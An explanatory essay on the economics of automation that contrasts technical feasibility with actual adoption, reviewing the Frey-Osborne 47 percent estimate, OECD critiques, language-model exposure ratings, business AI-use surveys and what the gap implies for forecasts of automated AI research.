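# Technical feasibility and actual adoption in the economics of automation, and what the gap implies for AI research labs

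## What separates work that can be automated from work that is

The economics of automation studies what happens when machines take over work that people used to do: how much output rises, which workers gain or lose, and how long the change takes. Much of the field starts by estimating what machines could do. Researchers compare a technology with the tasks that make up people's jobs and judge where the two overlap. The estimates are often large, and the best known is Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's figure that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. Counts of the work that firms have actually handed to machines are usually much lower.

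*Technical feasibility* means a machine can do a task to an acceptable standard, whatever it costs and whether or not anyone uses it. *Realized automation* is work that people used to do and machines now do. Much has to happen before feasible work is automated, and more before output rises.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) treats a job as a bundle of tasks, such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy. Machines take over individual tasks, and the job disappears only when the remaining tasks no longer justify paying a person. The paper used this approach to explain why, as economists had long noticed, firms with more computers also employed more college graduates. Many had concluded that technical change favours skilled workers, but Autor, Levy and Murnane objected that this names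 the correlation without explaining it.

Autor and colleagues call a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. They trace this ability to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. Computers also execute stored instructions, quickly and exactly. Much bookkeeping is routine in this sense. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque were not, although most adults can do both, because nobody could write down the rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had already described this difficulty: "We can know more than we can tell." The line between routine and nonroutine work reflected what was feasible around 2003. It has moved because machines have since taken on both of those tasks, using systems that learn from examples instead of written rules.

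The argument fits into one equation. Output Q depends on routine work by people (R), computers (C) and nonroutine work by people (N):

Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ Nᵝ

The exponent β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much nonroutine work matters. R and C are added together, so a clerk's routine hour and the equivalent amount of computing are interchangeable. Employers will pay no more for routine work than the computing would cost, so the routine wage falls as computers get cheaper. Some workers move into nonroutine tasks, which become more productive because routine input is now cheap and plentiful. The model assumes that firms switch to computers as soon as prices justify it, which is a fair simplification for four decades of data but a poor guide to any particular year.

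To test the idea, Autor and colleagues combined official descriptions of American occupations with data on who worked in them from 1960 to 1998. Labour moved from routine to nonroutine tasks mainly in the industries that were computerising fastest. The shift was negligible in the 1960s and accelerated in each later decade. Their model accounts for about 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect comes from changes in tasks within occupations, which counts of job titles would miss. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that these are associations, and say the ideal experiment would need two identical economies, only one of which got cheap computers.

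They also warn against the common assumption that a machine must reproduce everything a person does. Cash machines took over much of the bank teller's work, though they cannot verify a signature or make polite conversation while counting out the notes. Engineers can also simplify the surroundings so that an inflexible machine can do the job, as they do on an assembly line. How much work can be automated therefore depends partly on how far people are willing to redesign the task.

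### Replacing workers, helping them and creating new work

Technology can create work for people as well as take it away. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) distinguishes two effects. When capital takes over tasks from labour, a displacement effect always lowers labour's share of value added, and it can lower demand for labour even while productivity rises. When new tasks appear in which people have the advantage, a reinstatement effect raises both. The reinstatement effect has been large in the past. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

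Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three hypothetical AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to direct an untrained person step by step, so an airline no longer needs to pay for a mechanic's expertise. The second helps a trained mechanic take on harder repairs by reading diagnostic data, suggesting tests and filling in paperwork. The third prepares mechanics for new work by training them to maintain spacecraft, a skill few people yet have. All three are useful to the firm that buys them, but only the first replaces a mechanic's expertise. Acemoglu and colleagues add that most real technologies mix these types.

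A tool must be much more reliable to replace an expert than to help one. A tool that works alone has to be close to flawless almost all the time; people wouldn't use a spreadsheet that made up values. An expert can use a less reliable tool, such as a stethoscope, because the expert catches what it misses. The same AI system may therefore be useful for a task years before it can do the task alone. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be more effective as a collaborator than as a replacement in most cases, though the argument for that forecast weakens as error rates fall.

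Cost is a separate reason to expect automation to help workers before it replaces them. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats automation as a matter of degree, with the firm choosing how accurate a system to pay for. Good accuracy is often cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more because each further gain needs disproportionately more data and computing. A firm that minimises cost will therefore often automate the part that is cheap to automate and keep people for the rest, even where full automation is feasible. On this account, partial automation is often a lasting outcome rather than a step towards full automation.

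### Five steps from a feasible task to higher output

Technical capability can lead to economic effects in five steps: a task can technically be automated, automating it is profitable, a firm adopts the technology, the firm reorganises around it, and output rises. Any one of these can fail to happen even when the others do.

A task is not feasible to automate if a machine can do only a simplified version of it, or gets it right nine times in ten when the work needs much higher accuracy. Feasibility also depends on who would build the system. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year, should it choose to. A task can meet that definition even when no firm can buy a product that does it. *Exposure*, the rating behind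 many headline figures, is looser still. It measures how far a job's tasks overlap with what a technology can do, and it predicts neither adoption nor job loss.

A task that can be automated may not be worth automating. Automation is *cost-effective* when its full cost, including set-up and checking, is below the cost of the labour it replaces. A bakery that spends a few minutes a day inspecting loaves will never recover the price of a custom camera system, however well the camera works. Li and colleagues estimate that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate only about 11 percent of the pay for tasks that computer vision could do. In their model, the share rises sharply if one provider can spread the development cost over every firm with the same task. The estimate covers only computer vision, and they expect a considerably larger share once language models are included.

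Someone then has to decide to use the technology. Managers may not know that it would pay, or they may be waiting for a better version. They may also lack the staff to install it or face rules that require a person's signature. *Adoption* means actual use in production. An adoption figure means little without its unit, because a large share of firms can use a tool that affects only a small share of hours or tasks. Economists call the spread of a technology across its possible users *diffusion*.

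A firm can adopt a tool without reorganising its work. If a tool drafts a document in a minute but the document still goes through the same approvals, the customer notices little difference. To get more out of the tool, the firm has to change its processes, train people and put its data in order. Economists call spending on these changes *intangible capital*. Because official statistics miss most of it, measured productivity first understates the true figure and later overstates it, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve.

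Finally, saving time on one task raises output only if people can use that time. Often they cannot, because a *bottleneck*, a step that nobody has sped up, limits the whole process. Lawyers who draft contracts twice as fast do not close twice as many deals if the other side takes a month to reply.

### An example with 100 hours

The following numbers are invented to show how the links combine. Suppose an insurance industry, scaled down for convenience, spends 100 hours a week settling 100 claims. Staff numbers stay the same throughout.

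| Link | What falls away | Hours left |
|---|---|---|
| All work | | 100 |
| Feasible | 40 hours of negotiation, site visits and odd cases that machines cannot handle | 60 |
| Pays | 36 hours where set-up and checking cost more than the labour | 24 |
| Adopted | 12 hours in firms that have not taken up the technology | 12 |
| Reorganised | 6 hours that go back into checking and re-entering the machine's work, because procedures have not changed | 6 |
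| Raises output | 3 hours of freed time that staff spend waiting for outside medical reports | 3 |

Settling 100 claims now takes 94 hours, and staff put 97 hours to productive use, so the industry settles about 103 claims. Sixty percent of the work could feasibly be automated, but output rose by about 3 percent. If machines had taken over all 60 feasible hours at no cost and staff had used every freed hour to settle more claims, the industry would have settled 250.

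Several true descriptions of this industry can seem to contradict each other. Machines could do 60 percent of the work, and firms that do half the work have adopted the technology. Machines now do 12 percent of the old work but save 6 percent of the labour, because checking what they do is new work.

Because the shares multiply, no single link explains the small result. If machines improved until 90 hours were feasible and nothing else changed, output would rise by about 5 percent instead of 3. Usually something else would change, since a better machine tends to need less checking and so is also profitable in more places. The example therefore understates the gain wherever one improvement raises several shares. It also assumes that firms use the time saved to produce more, when they might instead cut staff and hold output steady.

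Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the economy-wide gain from AI by multiplying the fraction of tasks it affects by the average cost saving on those tasks, a shortcut based on a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, explains how the fraction is calculated. About 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI, and firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those, which gives 4.6 percent of the economy. The estimate accounts for feasibility, profitability and the saving per task, but it has no separate term for firms that are slow to adopt AI or that adopt it without reorganising, so it describes an economy in which adoption and reorganisation have already happened.

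### What a date for automated AI research refers to

The companies that build the most capable AI systems want those systems to do AI research, and their leaders have given dates for this. According to Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Sam Altman of OpenAI expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was a few years away. Read literally, these are estimates of when a system might be able to do the work. They don't cover when a lab will find that the system costs less than its researchers' time, when it will hand over the work, or when its models will improve faster as a result.

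Even careful survey questions blur the distinction between feasibility and adoption. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers" and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, though "cheaply" already brings in cost. In the answers, collected in late 2023, the even-odds date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, with AI researcher among the example occupations respondents were asked about first. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ; one possibility they raise is that some respondents took full automation of an occupation to require adoption, despite the instructions. These dates are now old, but the same confusion may well persist in newer forecasts.

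There may also be no single date to find. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into generating and choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They count as automation anything from using AI to suggest hypotheses to having teams of artificial researchers do all of these steps. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading labs and universities in August and September 2025. The participants largely expected AI to develop gradually from assistants or tools into autonomous AI developers, but disagreed about what would follow. In terms of the aircraft example, a lab would have systems that help its researchers for some time before it had any that replace them, and its reported use of AI could be very high during that time.

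This is why Chan and colleagues want labs to track more than test scores. They treat evaluations of what AI systems can do as early signs of whether AI research could be automated. To measure how far it is automated, they would use staff surveys, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and records of how researchers spend their time. They also suggest tracking headcount and the split of spending between labour and capital. Most existing data are test scores, and most of the tests concern software engineering, which leaves out the choice of what to research. Chan and colleagues think some acceleration is plausible, but that shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI systems into real work could make it smaller than the scores suggest.

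## How economists estimate which work machines could do

Nobody can test machines on every task in an economy, so estimates of technical feasibility start from judgement. Researchers ask experts in the technology which jobs it could do, then use survey descriptions of work to extend the answers to other jobs. The estimates can depend more on how researchers extend the answers than on the answers themselves. Three teams that relied on the same expert opinions estimated that 47, 9 and 10 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

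### From 70 occupations to 47 percent

The highest figure comes from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 working paper that a journal published in 2017. Frey studies work and technology at Oxford, and Osborne studies machine learning there. They kept the task model of Autor and colleagues but argued that machines were no longer confined to routine work. Because machine learning could now find patterns without anyone writing the rules, they argued, machines could do almost any task for which someone had collected enough data.

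The exceptions were tasks that ran into "engineering bottlenecks", meaning problems engineers had not solved. Robots handled irregular objects badly, especially in cluttered places such as homes. Programmers could write software that produced novel things but could not specify which of them people would value, and that protected creative work from automation. Software was also poor at recognising emotion in real time, which protected negotiation, persuasion and care.

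Frey and Osborne then classified real occupations using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation involves. With a group of machine learning researchers, and drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, they read the descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each 1 or 0. An occupation got a 1 only if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming the relevant data existed. They chose occupations they felt sure how to label. The 37 occupations labelled 1 include cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants, and the 33 labelled 0 include surgeons, plumbers and physicists. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019), a critique of the method, reprints the list.

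To extend their analysis from 70 occupations to the whole economy, Frey and Osborne picked nine O*NET variables to stand for the unsolved problems. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represent perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represent creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represent social intelligence. For most of these variables, O*NET gives the level a job demands. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is a low level and open-heart surgery is a high one.

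They did the extending with a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that works by resemblance. Picture each occupation as a point in a space with nine dimensions, one for each variable, so that occupations with similar demands lie close together. For an unlabelled occupation, the method calculates a number *f*, which is high if the labelled occupations nearby are mostly 1s and low if they are mostly 0s. Near neighbours count for more than distant ones. A formula then turns *f* into a probability:

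P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, an *f* of 0.85 gives 70 percent, and an *f* of 4 gives 98 percent. An occupation that resembles none of the labelled ones also gets roughly 50 percent. Unlike a simple weighted sum, the method can pick up combinations, such as a variable that matters only when another is high.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 labels and predicting the other half, and they repeated this 100 times with different halves. Their score was the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 above a randomly chosen one labelled 0. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. Their classifier scored 0.894, and a simpler linear model scored 0.827.

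They then scored all 702 occupations for which they had data, covering about 97 percent of American employment in 2010. They counted occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high risk, and 47 percent of workers were in them. Another 19 percent were in the middle band, and 33 percent were in occupations below 0.3. Most transport, office and factory workers fell into the high band, along with many in sales and services. Managers, teachers, doctors, engineers and scientists mostly fell into the low band. Pay and education both fell steeply as the probability rose.

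Frey and Osborne estimated capability and wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out future wages, equipment prices, regulation and public resistance. They also left out differences between people in the same occupation, and cases where a machine takes over some tasks and frees the worker for others.

### What individual workers do

Critics focused on the differences between people in the same occupation. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. An occupation that looks automatable on average may therefore include few workers whose own jobs are automatable.

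To study individual jobs, Arntz and colleagues used PIAAC, an OECD survey of adult skills that asks people how often they do things such as presenting, selling, solving problems and working with their hands. They converted the answers into shares of working time. They relied on Frey and Osborne's scores for what machines can do and did not ask any new experts.

The two sources were hard to combine because the survey recorded occupations only in broad groups. A worker could therefore match several of the original scores, with no way to tell which was right. Arntz and colleagues entered each American respondent several times, once with each possible score, and estimated an equation linking the scores to respondents' tasks and personal characteristics. They then gave more weight to the scores closest to the equation's prediction for that person, estimated the equation again, and repeated these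 steps until the weights stopped changing. They used the final equation to give each worker an individual score, both in the United States and in 20 other countries.

Nine percent of American workers scored 70 percent or more, the same as the average across the 21 countries. The share ranged from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Austria and Germany. Workers scored lower if they spent more time influencing people, giving presentations, reading professional publications or using a programming language, and higher if they spent more time selling or using their fingers and hands.

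A second OECD paper, Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), matched the two sources more closely. It covered 32 countries, used a finer classification of occupations and kept closer to the original list of unsolved problems. Nedelkoska and Quintini estimated the equation on Canadian data, because the Canadian part of the survey records occupations in detail, and then applied it to the other countries (Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge, 2023, *The future of employment revisited*).

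This raised the total only a little. Using the same 70 percent cut-off, Nedelkoska and Quintini found 14 percent of jobs at high risk and another 32 percent with a risk between 50 and 70 percent. In *Automation and the future of work*, their reply to both OECD papers, Osborne and Frey (2018) note that the high-risk share ran from 6 percent in Norway to 33 percent in Slovakia. Lorenz and colleagues put the United States share at 10 percent.

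### How one occupation gives two answers

Bookkeeping clerks illustrate how the totals are calculated. They were not among the 70 labelled occupations, so the classifier scored them. It gave them 98 percent, presumably because the nine variables make them resemble file clerks and data entry keyers, whom the researchers had labelled 1. Since 98 percent is above the 70 percent threshold, every bookkeeping clerk in the country counts towards the 47 percent.

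Arntz and colleagues found that only 24 percent of such clerks can do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact, both of which are hard to automate. A method that scores people individually can put a clerk who enters invoices alone above the cut-off and a colleague who spends half the day with clients below it. If only the 24 percent stayed above, the occupation would add about a quarter of its workers to the total instead of all of them. Among retail salespeople, whose original score is 92 percent, only 4 percent can do their job without group work or face-to-face contact.

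The 24 percent figure illustrates the argument but does not estimate how many clerks are at high risk. Arntz and colleagues took it from a separate survey because PIAAC could not identify bookkeeping clerks. Clerks who have some contact with colleagues could still lose their jobs. Suppose ten clerks each spend 70 percent of their time on ledgers and 30 percent talking to people. If a machine takes over the ledgers, all ten still have work to do, but three clerks could do all of it. A count of fully automatable jobs would give zero, although machines could do 70 percent of the work.

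The cut-off also makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Arntz and colleagues give the average American job an automation score of 38 percent. The average in Frey and Osborne's data must lie between about 39 and 70 percent, given how many workers fall into each of their three bands. So the average fell by less than half, while the share of workers above the cut-off fell by four-fifths. The newer equation moved many workers from the extremes towards the middle, and a modest change in score, such as from 75 to 65, is enough to put a worker below the cut-off.

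### Frey and Osborne's reply

In their reply, Osborne and Frey repeated that they had made no prediction and added that their study "said nothing about the pace" of automation. The first claim is fair, but the second is not quite right. The original paper suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with high-scoring occupations likely to be automated "relatively soon", and mentioned "a decade or two". This gave readers some reason to take 47 percent as a forecast.

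Osborne and Frey doubted that work varies enough within an occupation to explain the gap. They argued that taxi drivers and cashiers do much the same work everywhere, and that where tasks do vary, firms will simplify them to suit the machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on soil and weather, and nearly all of them ended up with tractors. This is a good point about the long run, but it relies on firms reorganising the work, which is a separate step from a machine being able to do the work as it stands.

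They also found that the equation in the first OECD paper includes sex, age, education and income, so it oddly rates a female taxi driver with a doctorate as harder to replace than a man who has driven for decades. The annex to Arntz and colleagues' paper confirms that being a woman, having a degree and earning more all lower the score. If the equation has the logistic form usual for this method, a degree by itself would lower the score of a worker with little schooling from 75 percent to about 65, which is below the high-risk group. These variables are not reasons why a machine could or could not do the job, though they can be defended as clues to what someone does, since the survey's occupational groups are so broad.

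This flaw cannot account for much of the gap, though. Nedelkoska and Quintini left out the demographic variables, and their estimate for the United States was still only 10 percent.

The strongest argument in Osborne and Frey's reply is that each model should be judged by how well it predicts expert labels that the researchers had held back, because the expert labels are the only direct evidence on automatability in any of the three studies. By that test, their flexible classifier beats the linear model in the second OECD paper. But the test measures agreement with the experts, who may be wrong. The experts had labelled waiters as not automatable, the classifier disagreed, and in 2016 a restaurant chain called Eatsa opened without waiters. Osborne and Frey count this case as a success for the classifier, which is hard to reconcile with judging models by their agreement with the labels. Eatsa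 shows at most that a restaurant can redesign its service so that it does not need waiters.

Later work suggests that the reply was at least partly right about why the numbers differ. Lorenz and colleagues compared both kinds of model on a new set of expert opinions about Austrian occupations. Scoring individual workers lowered the share at high risk, but the choice of model also mattered. Even when both models allowed for differences between workers in the same occupation, the one that learned from yes-or-no labels found far more jobs at risk than the one that learned from fractions, as Arntz and colleagues' equation does. Training on yes-or-no labels tends to push scores closer to 0 or 1 than training on fractions does.

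Coelli and Borland, who reject the 47 percent estimate, also doubt the OECD explanation for the lower figure. In a footnote, they attribute most of the gap to the survey's broad occupational groups and limited list of tasks rather than to real differences between workers in the same occupation. They base this on their own unpublished paper. The second OECD paper is some evidence against their explanation, because it used finer groups and still produced a low estimate.

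### Doubts about the labels and the cut-off

All three estimates depend on the 70 labels, and Coelli and Borland think the labels contain serious errors. Accountants and auditors got a 1, meaning that machines could do all of their tasks, but the O*NET list for that occupation includes interviewing workers, advising managers and designing new accounting systems. Frey and Osborne do not explain how the group settled disagreements. They also told the group to assume that the data a machine would need already existed, although collecting information is a large part of many professional jobs. Twelve of the 13 non-routine cognitive occupations with a 1 have average or above-average scores for the importance and level of "getting information".

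A later panel gives some idea of how stable such judgements are. In the winter of 2017–18, Lorenz and colleagues asked 35 Austrian industry representatives and machine learning specialists whether algorithms or robots would take over a significant degree of the tasks in each of roughly 100 common occupations within ten years. This question was easier to say yes to than the earlier one. For bookkeeping clerks 93 percent said yes, and for childcare workers 3 percent. But the panel reached 75 percent agreement on only 45 occupations. Accountants were not among them, with 63 percent saying yes. For software developers 36 percent said yes, though people in the field would probably revise that judgement today.

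Frey and Osborne's nine variables do not all predict risk in the expected direction. If manual skill is hard to automate, occupations that demand a lot of it should score as low risk. In their results these occupations score as higher risk, with average manual dexterity of 22 in the low-risk band and 36 in the high-risk band. Coelli and Borland trace this to the labels, which show no relation to dexterity. Sewing machine operators and electronics assemblers, for example, were both labelled 1, meaning automatable. They add that if a single unsolved problem is enough to stop a machine, a job with one very demanding task should score as low risk however easy the rest is, and it is unclear whether the classifier can represent that.

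Nothing in the method justifies 0.7 as the cut-off for high risk, so Coelli and Borland recalculated the high-risk share with other cut-offs. They also fitted a logistic regression to the same 70 labels. This standard model turns a weighted sum of the nine variables into a probability.

| Cut-off for high risk | Workers at high risk, original scores | Workers at high risk, plain logistic regression |
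|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| 0.70 | 48.2% | 53.9% |
| 0.90 | 31.2% | 37.6% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% |

The second row gives 48.2 percent rather than 47 because their employment data exclude the self-employed. With the original scores, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 halves the total. Many occupations score near 0 or 1 and few score in the middle, which Frey and Osborne interpreted as two waves of automation with a plateau between them. Coelli and Borland think this shape is more likely a by-product of fitting this type of model to labels split almost evenly between 1s and 0s. When they later compared the scores with changes in employment, the scores added little to the older distinction between routine and nonroutine work.

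The 47 percent estimate is therefore a weak basis for any precise claim. The 9 percent estimate is no better, because Arntz and colleagues fitted their equation to the same scores and used the same cutoff. The ranking of occupations is more reliable than either total. The Austrian panel also put clerks, drivers and cashiers near the top, and carers and teachers near the bottom.

### Rating tasks for language models

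Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also changed the ranking. The best-known rating for them is in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They also started from O*NET, but they rated individual tasks and used a different criterion, which was whether access to a language model would let a person finish the task in half the time or less with no loss of quality.

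Human raters and, separately, the language model GPT-4 sorted each task into one of three main groups. A task was directly exposed if the model alone would halve the time it took, as it might for drafting a routine letter. A task was indirectly exposed if halving the time would also require software that could be built around the model, such as a tool that searches a firm's own files. All other tasks were unexposed.

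The total depends on how indirectly exposed tasks are counted. A hypothetical occupation might have ten equally important tasks, of which two are directly exposed, four indirectly and four not at all. Counting only direct exposure gives 20 percent, and counting indirect exposure in full gives 60 percent. Eloundou and colleagues used a compromise that counts indirect exposure at half weight, which gives 40 percent.

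They estimated that a language model alone could speed up about 15 percent of tasks in the American economy in this way, and that added software would raise the share to between 47 and 56 percent. About 80 percent of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent had at least half. The 47 percent here matches Frey and Osborne's figure only by coincidence. Theirs counts workers in occupations that a machine might take over entirely, while this one counts tasks that a person with a machine might do twice as fast. The 20 percent of tasks that Acemoglu treats as exposed to AI comes from these ratings.

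Frey and Osborne found the greatest risk among the low-paid, whereas Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure rose with income over most of the range. Programming lowered a worker's score in Arntz and colleagues' equation but went with high exposure in Eloundou and colleagues' study. Frey and Osborne used mathematicians to illustrate why creative work was safe. Ten years later, human raters judged every task on the mathematicians' list to be exposed when indirect exposure was counted in full. Part of the reversal comes from a change in the question, since helping a mathematician is easier than replacing one. The rest suggests that the 2013 list of unsolved problems reflected what engineers found hard at the time.

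In ratings made in 2023, the direct group reflects that year's models, and a better model moves tasks into it. The indirect group is closer to a forecast, because much of the software it assumes did not yet exist. As companies build that software, the widest total may not change, even though machines can do much more.

Some newer ratings add more detail about workers than about machines. In *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025) compare 108 countries with about 89 percent of the world's jobs. They find that workers in poor countries are much less exposed than workers in rich ones, largely because people in the same occupation do different tasks. This counts against Osborne and Frey's view that such differences are minor, at least across countries. But the index they adapt dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, so their results don't measure what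 current systems can do.

Future Skills Centre's *Machine learning and the labour market* (2026) estimates how suitable Canadian occupations are for machine learning and which workers hold the exposed jobs. Ratings published in 2026 are up to date only if someone has reassessed the tasks with recent systems in mind. Few readers will check this, because the occupations and survey data look current either way.

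### What the ratings leave out

None of these methods estimates whether automating a task would be profitable or whether any firm would do it. They also cover only existing jobs. O*NET lists what people do now, so it cannot include the work of setting up, checking and correcting a machine that nobody has installed, or jobs that do not exist yet. Arntz and colleagues stress that workers shift towards tasks that machines complement, and that cheaper production can raise demand for labour elsewhere. They cite one estimate that computerisation added a net 11.6 million jobs across 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010.

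Scoring tasks one by one also leaves out how they depend on one another. A rater may mark eight of an occupation's ten tasks as feasible, but somebody still has to pass work between the machine and the person and notice unusual cases. If the tasks are closely linked, the eight may be worth automating only together with the other two, or not at all. The ratings are also little guide to reliability, since raters judging "equivalent quality" picture a typical result under ordinary conditions.

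The hardest problem is that nobody can check the estimates directly. Frey and Osborne concede that one can tell whether an occupation was computerisable only once someone has computerised it. If an occupation with a high score has not been computerised after ten years, perhaps machines could not do the work, or perhaps they could but it cost too much, or perhaps no firm got round to it.

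## How much of that work machines do

Economists have no direct check on feasibility estimates, so they look for indirect evidence. They can see what happened to employment in jobs that earlier studies rated as risky, or they can look at current use of the technology. Neither approach measures how much work has actually been automated, and estimates of use vary widely depending on whether researchers count firms, workers, hours or tasks.

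### Jobs at high risk in 2012

Two OECD researchers, Georgieff and Milanez, have tested the organisation's own ratings in this way. They compared Nedelkoska and Quintini's ratings, which rest on survey data from 2012, with changes in employment between 2012 and 2019. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) summarises their work. They sorted workers in 21 countries into 38 occupations, ranked the occupations by average risk and compared the riskier half with the safer half. "High risk" here therefore means the riskier half of occupations, a much broader group than the 14 percent in Nedelkoska and Quintini's estimate.

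Total employment rose in every country, by between 3.3 percent in Finland and 23.5 percent in Ireland. It grew by 18 percent in the safer occupations and by 6 percent in the riskier ones. These are simple averages, so a small occupation counts as much as a large one. There were exceptions to this pattern. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk of all, but their employment grew faster than that of any other occupation except information technology professionals.

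Countries with more jobs at risk of automation did not have slower employment growth, and neither did countries that installed more robots. There is some evidence that productivity grew faster in those with more jobs at risk. The OECD suggests that automation lowered prices, which raised sales and created jobs elsewhere.

Rising employment does not show that the risk estimates were wrong. Suppose machines take over a fifth of the work needed to make a product, and sales rise by 30 percent because the product is cheaper. Employers then need 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times as many workers, a 4 percent increase. Falling employment would not show that the estimates were right either, since an occupation can shrink because customers lose interest or production moves abroad.

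The gap between 6 and 18 percent is more informative, and the OECD concludes from it that its ratings were good predictors of employment growth. But the two halves also differed in ways unrelated to machines. In 2012, 74 percent of workers with little education were in the riskier half, compared with 13 percent of highly educated workers. By 2019 the low-educated share of the working-age population had fallen by 4 percentage points, so employers in the riskier occupations may have hired fewer people partly because fewer low-educated workers were available.

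Similarly, a rating of jobs that could move abroad identified about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later employment in most of them had still grown at a healthy rate. In a study for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) cite this case as a reason for humility about predictions based on exposure.

### Firms, workers, hours and tasks

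The measured extent of AI use depends heavily on the unit. In an invented economy, 100 firms employ 1,000 people, who each work 40 hours a week. Twenty firms employ 30 people each, and the other 80 employ five each. Twelve of the large firms and eight of the small ones use AI. In those firms, 300 people each use it for four hours a week, which is 1,200 of the economy's 40,000 weekly hours. The workforce does 50 kinds of task, and somebody uses AI for 25 of them. AI is therefore used by 20% of firms, which employ 40% of workers. It is used by 30% of workers, in 3% of working hours and for 50% of the kinds of task.

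Now suppose only two of the large firms use AI, but all 60 of their employees use it all week for just two kinds of task.

| Share using AI | Light use in many firms | Heavy use in two firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 20% | 2% |
| Workers | 30% | 6% |
| Hours | 3% | 6% |
| Kinds of task | 50% | 4% |

Adoption is ten times higher in the first economy when counted by firms, but twice as high in the second when counted by hours. The share of firms using a tool doesn't show how many people in each firm use it, and the share of workers doesn't show how long they use it. The share of tasks can be high even if only a few people use AI for each one.

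Even the share of work hours spent using AI does not measure how much work has been automated, because an hour spent correcting an AI draft may replace two hours of writing or only fifty minutes.

### How many firms use AI

The main official source for American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau divides a sample of 1.2 million businesses into groups of about 200,000 and surveys one group every two weeks, so each business responds every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

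Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services", which left out firms that used AI only for marketing or accounts. The share answering yes rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation. When the Bureau changed the question to ask about use in "any of its business functions", the share jumped to 17.3 percent.

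The new series has risen steadily. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the rate between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026. By early October it had reached 24.6 percent, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that tracks the Census figures. The 2025 change in wording therefore raised the reported rate by about as much as nearly eleven months of growth did afterwards, so joining the two series into one line would show a surge that did not happen.

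The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, following an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", explains that this was formerly called AI, and lists new examples. The first two readings were 24.2 percent and 25.0 percent, the second covering the two weeks to November 1. The new term seems to have made little difference so far, though two surveys are limited evidence.

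About a quarter of American businesses with employees use AI for something, and large firms are more likely to use it. Willison averaged six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1 percent of those with five to nine. The overall rate is therefore higher when large firms get more weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, found that 18 percent of firms used AI, but that those firms employed 32 percent of workers.

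The same study found that 57 percent of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, looked for deeper use among the largest listed American companies. They extracted the passages about AI from each company's annual report to regulators and had a language model score them from 1, for no sign of adoption, to 5, for AI at the core of the business. In 2025, 11 percent of companies scored 5 and another 10 percent scored 4, which means AI in production with an expected financial result. Two-thirds of the companies that scored 4 or 5 were technology companies. The scores depend on what companies choose to report, but the law penalises false statements in these reports, so the reports are probably more reliable than press releases.

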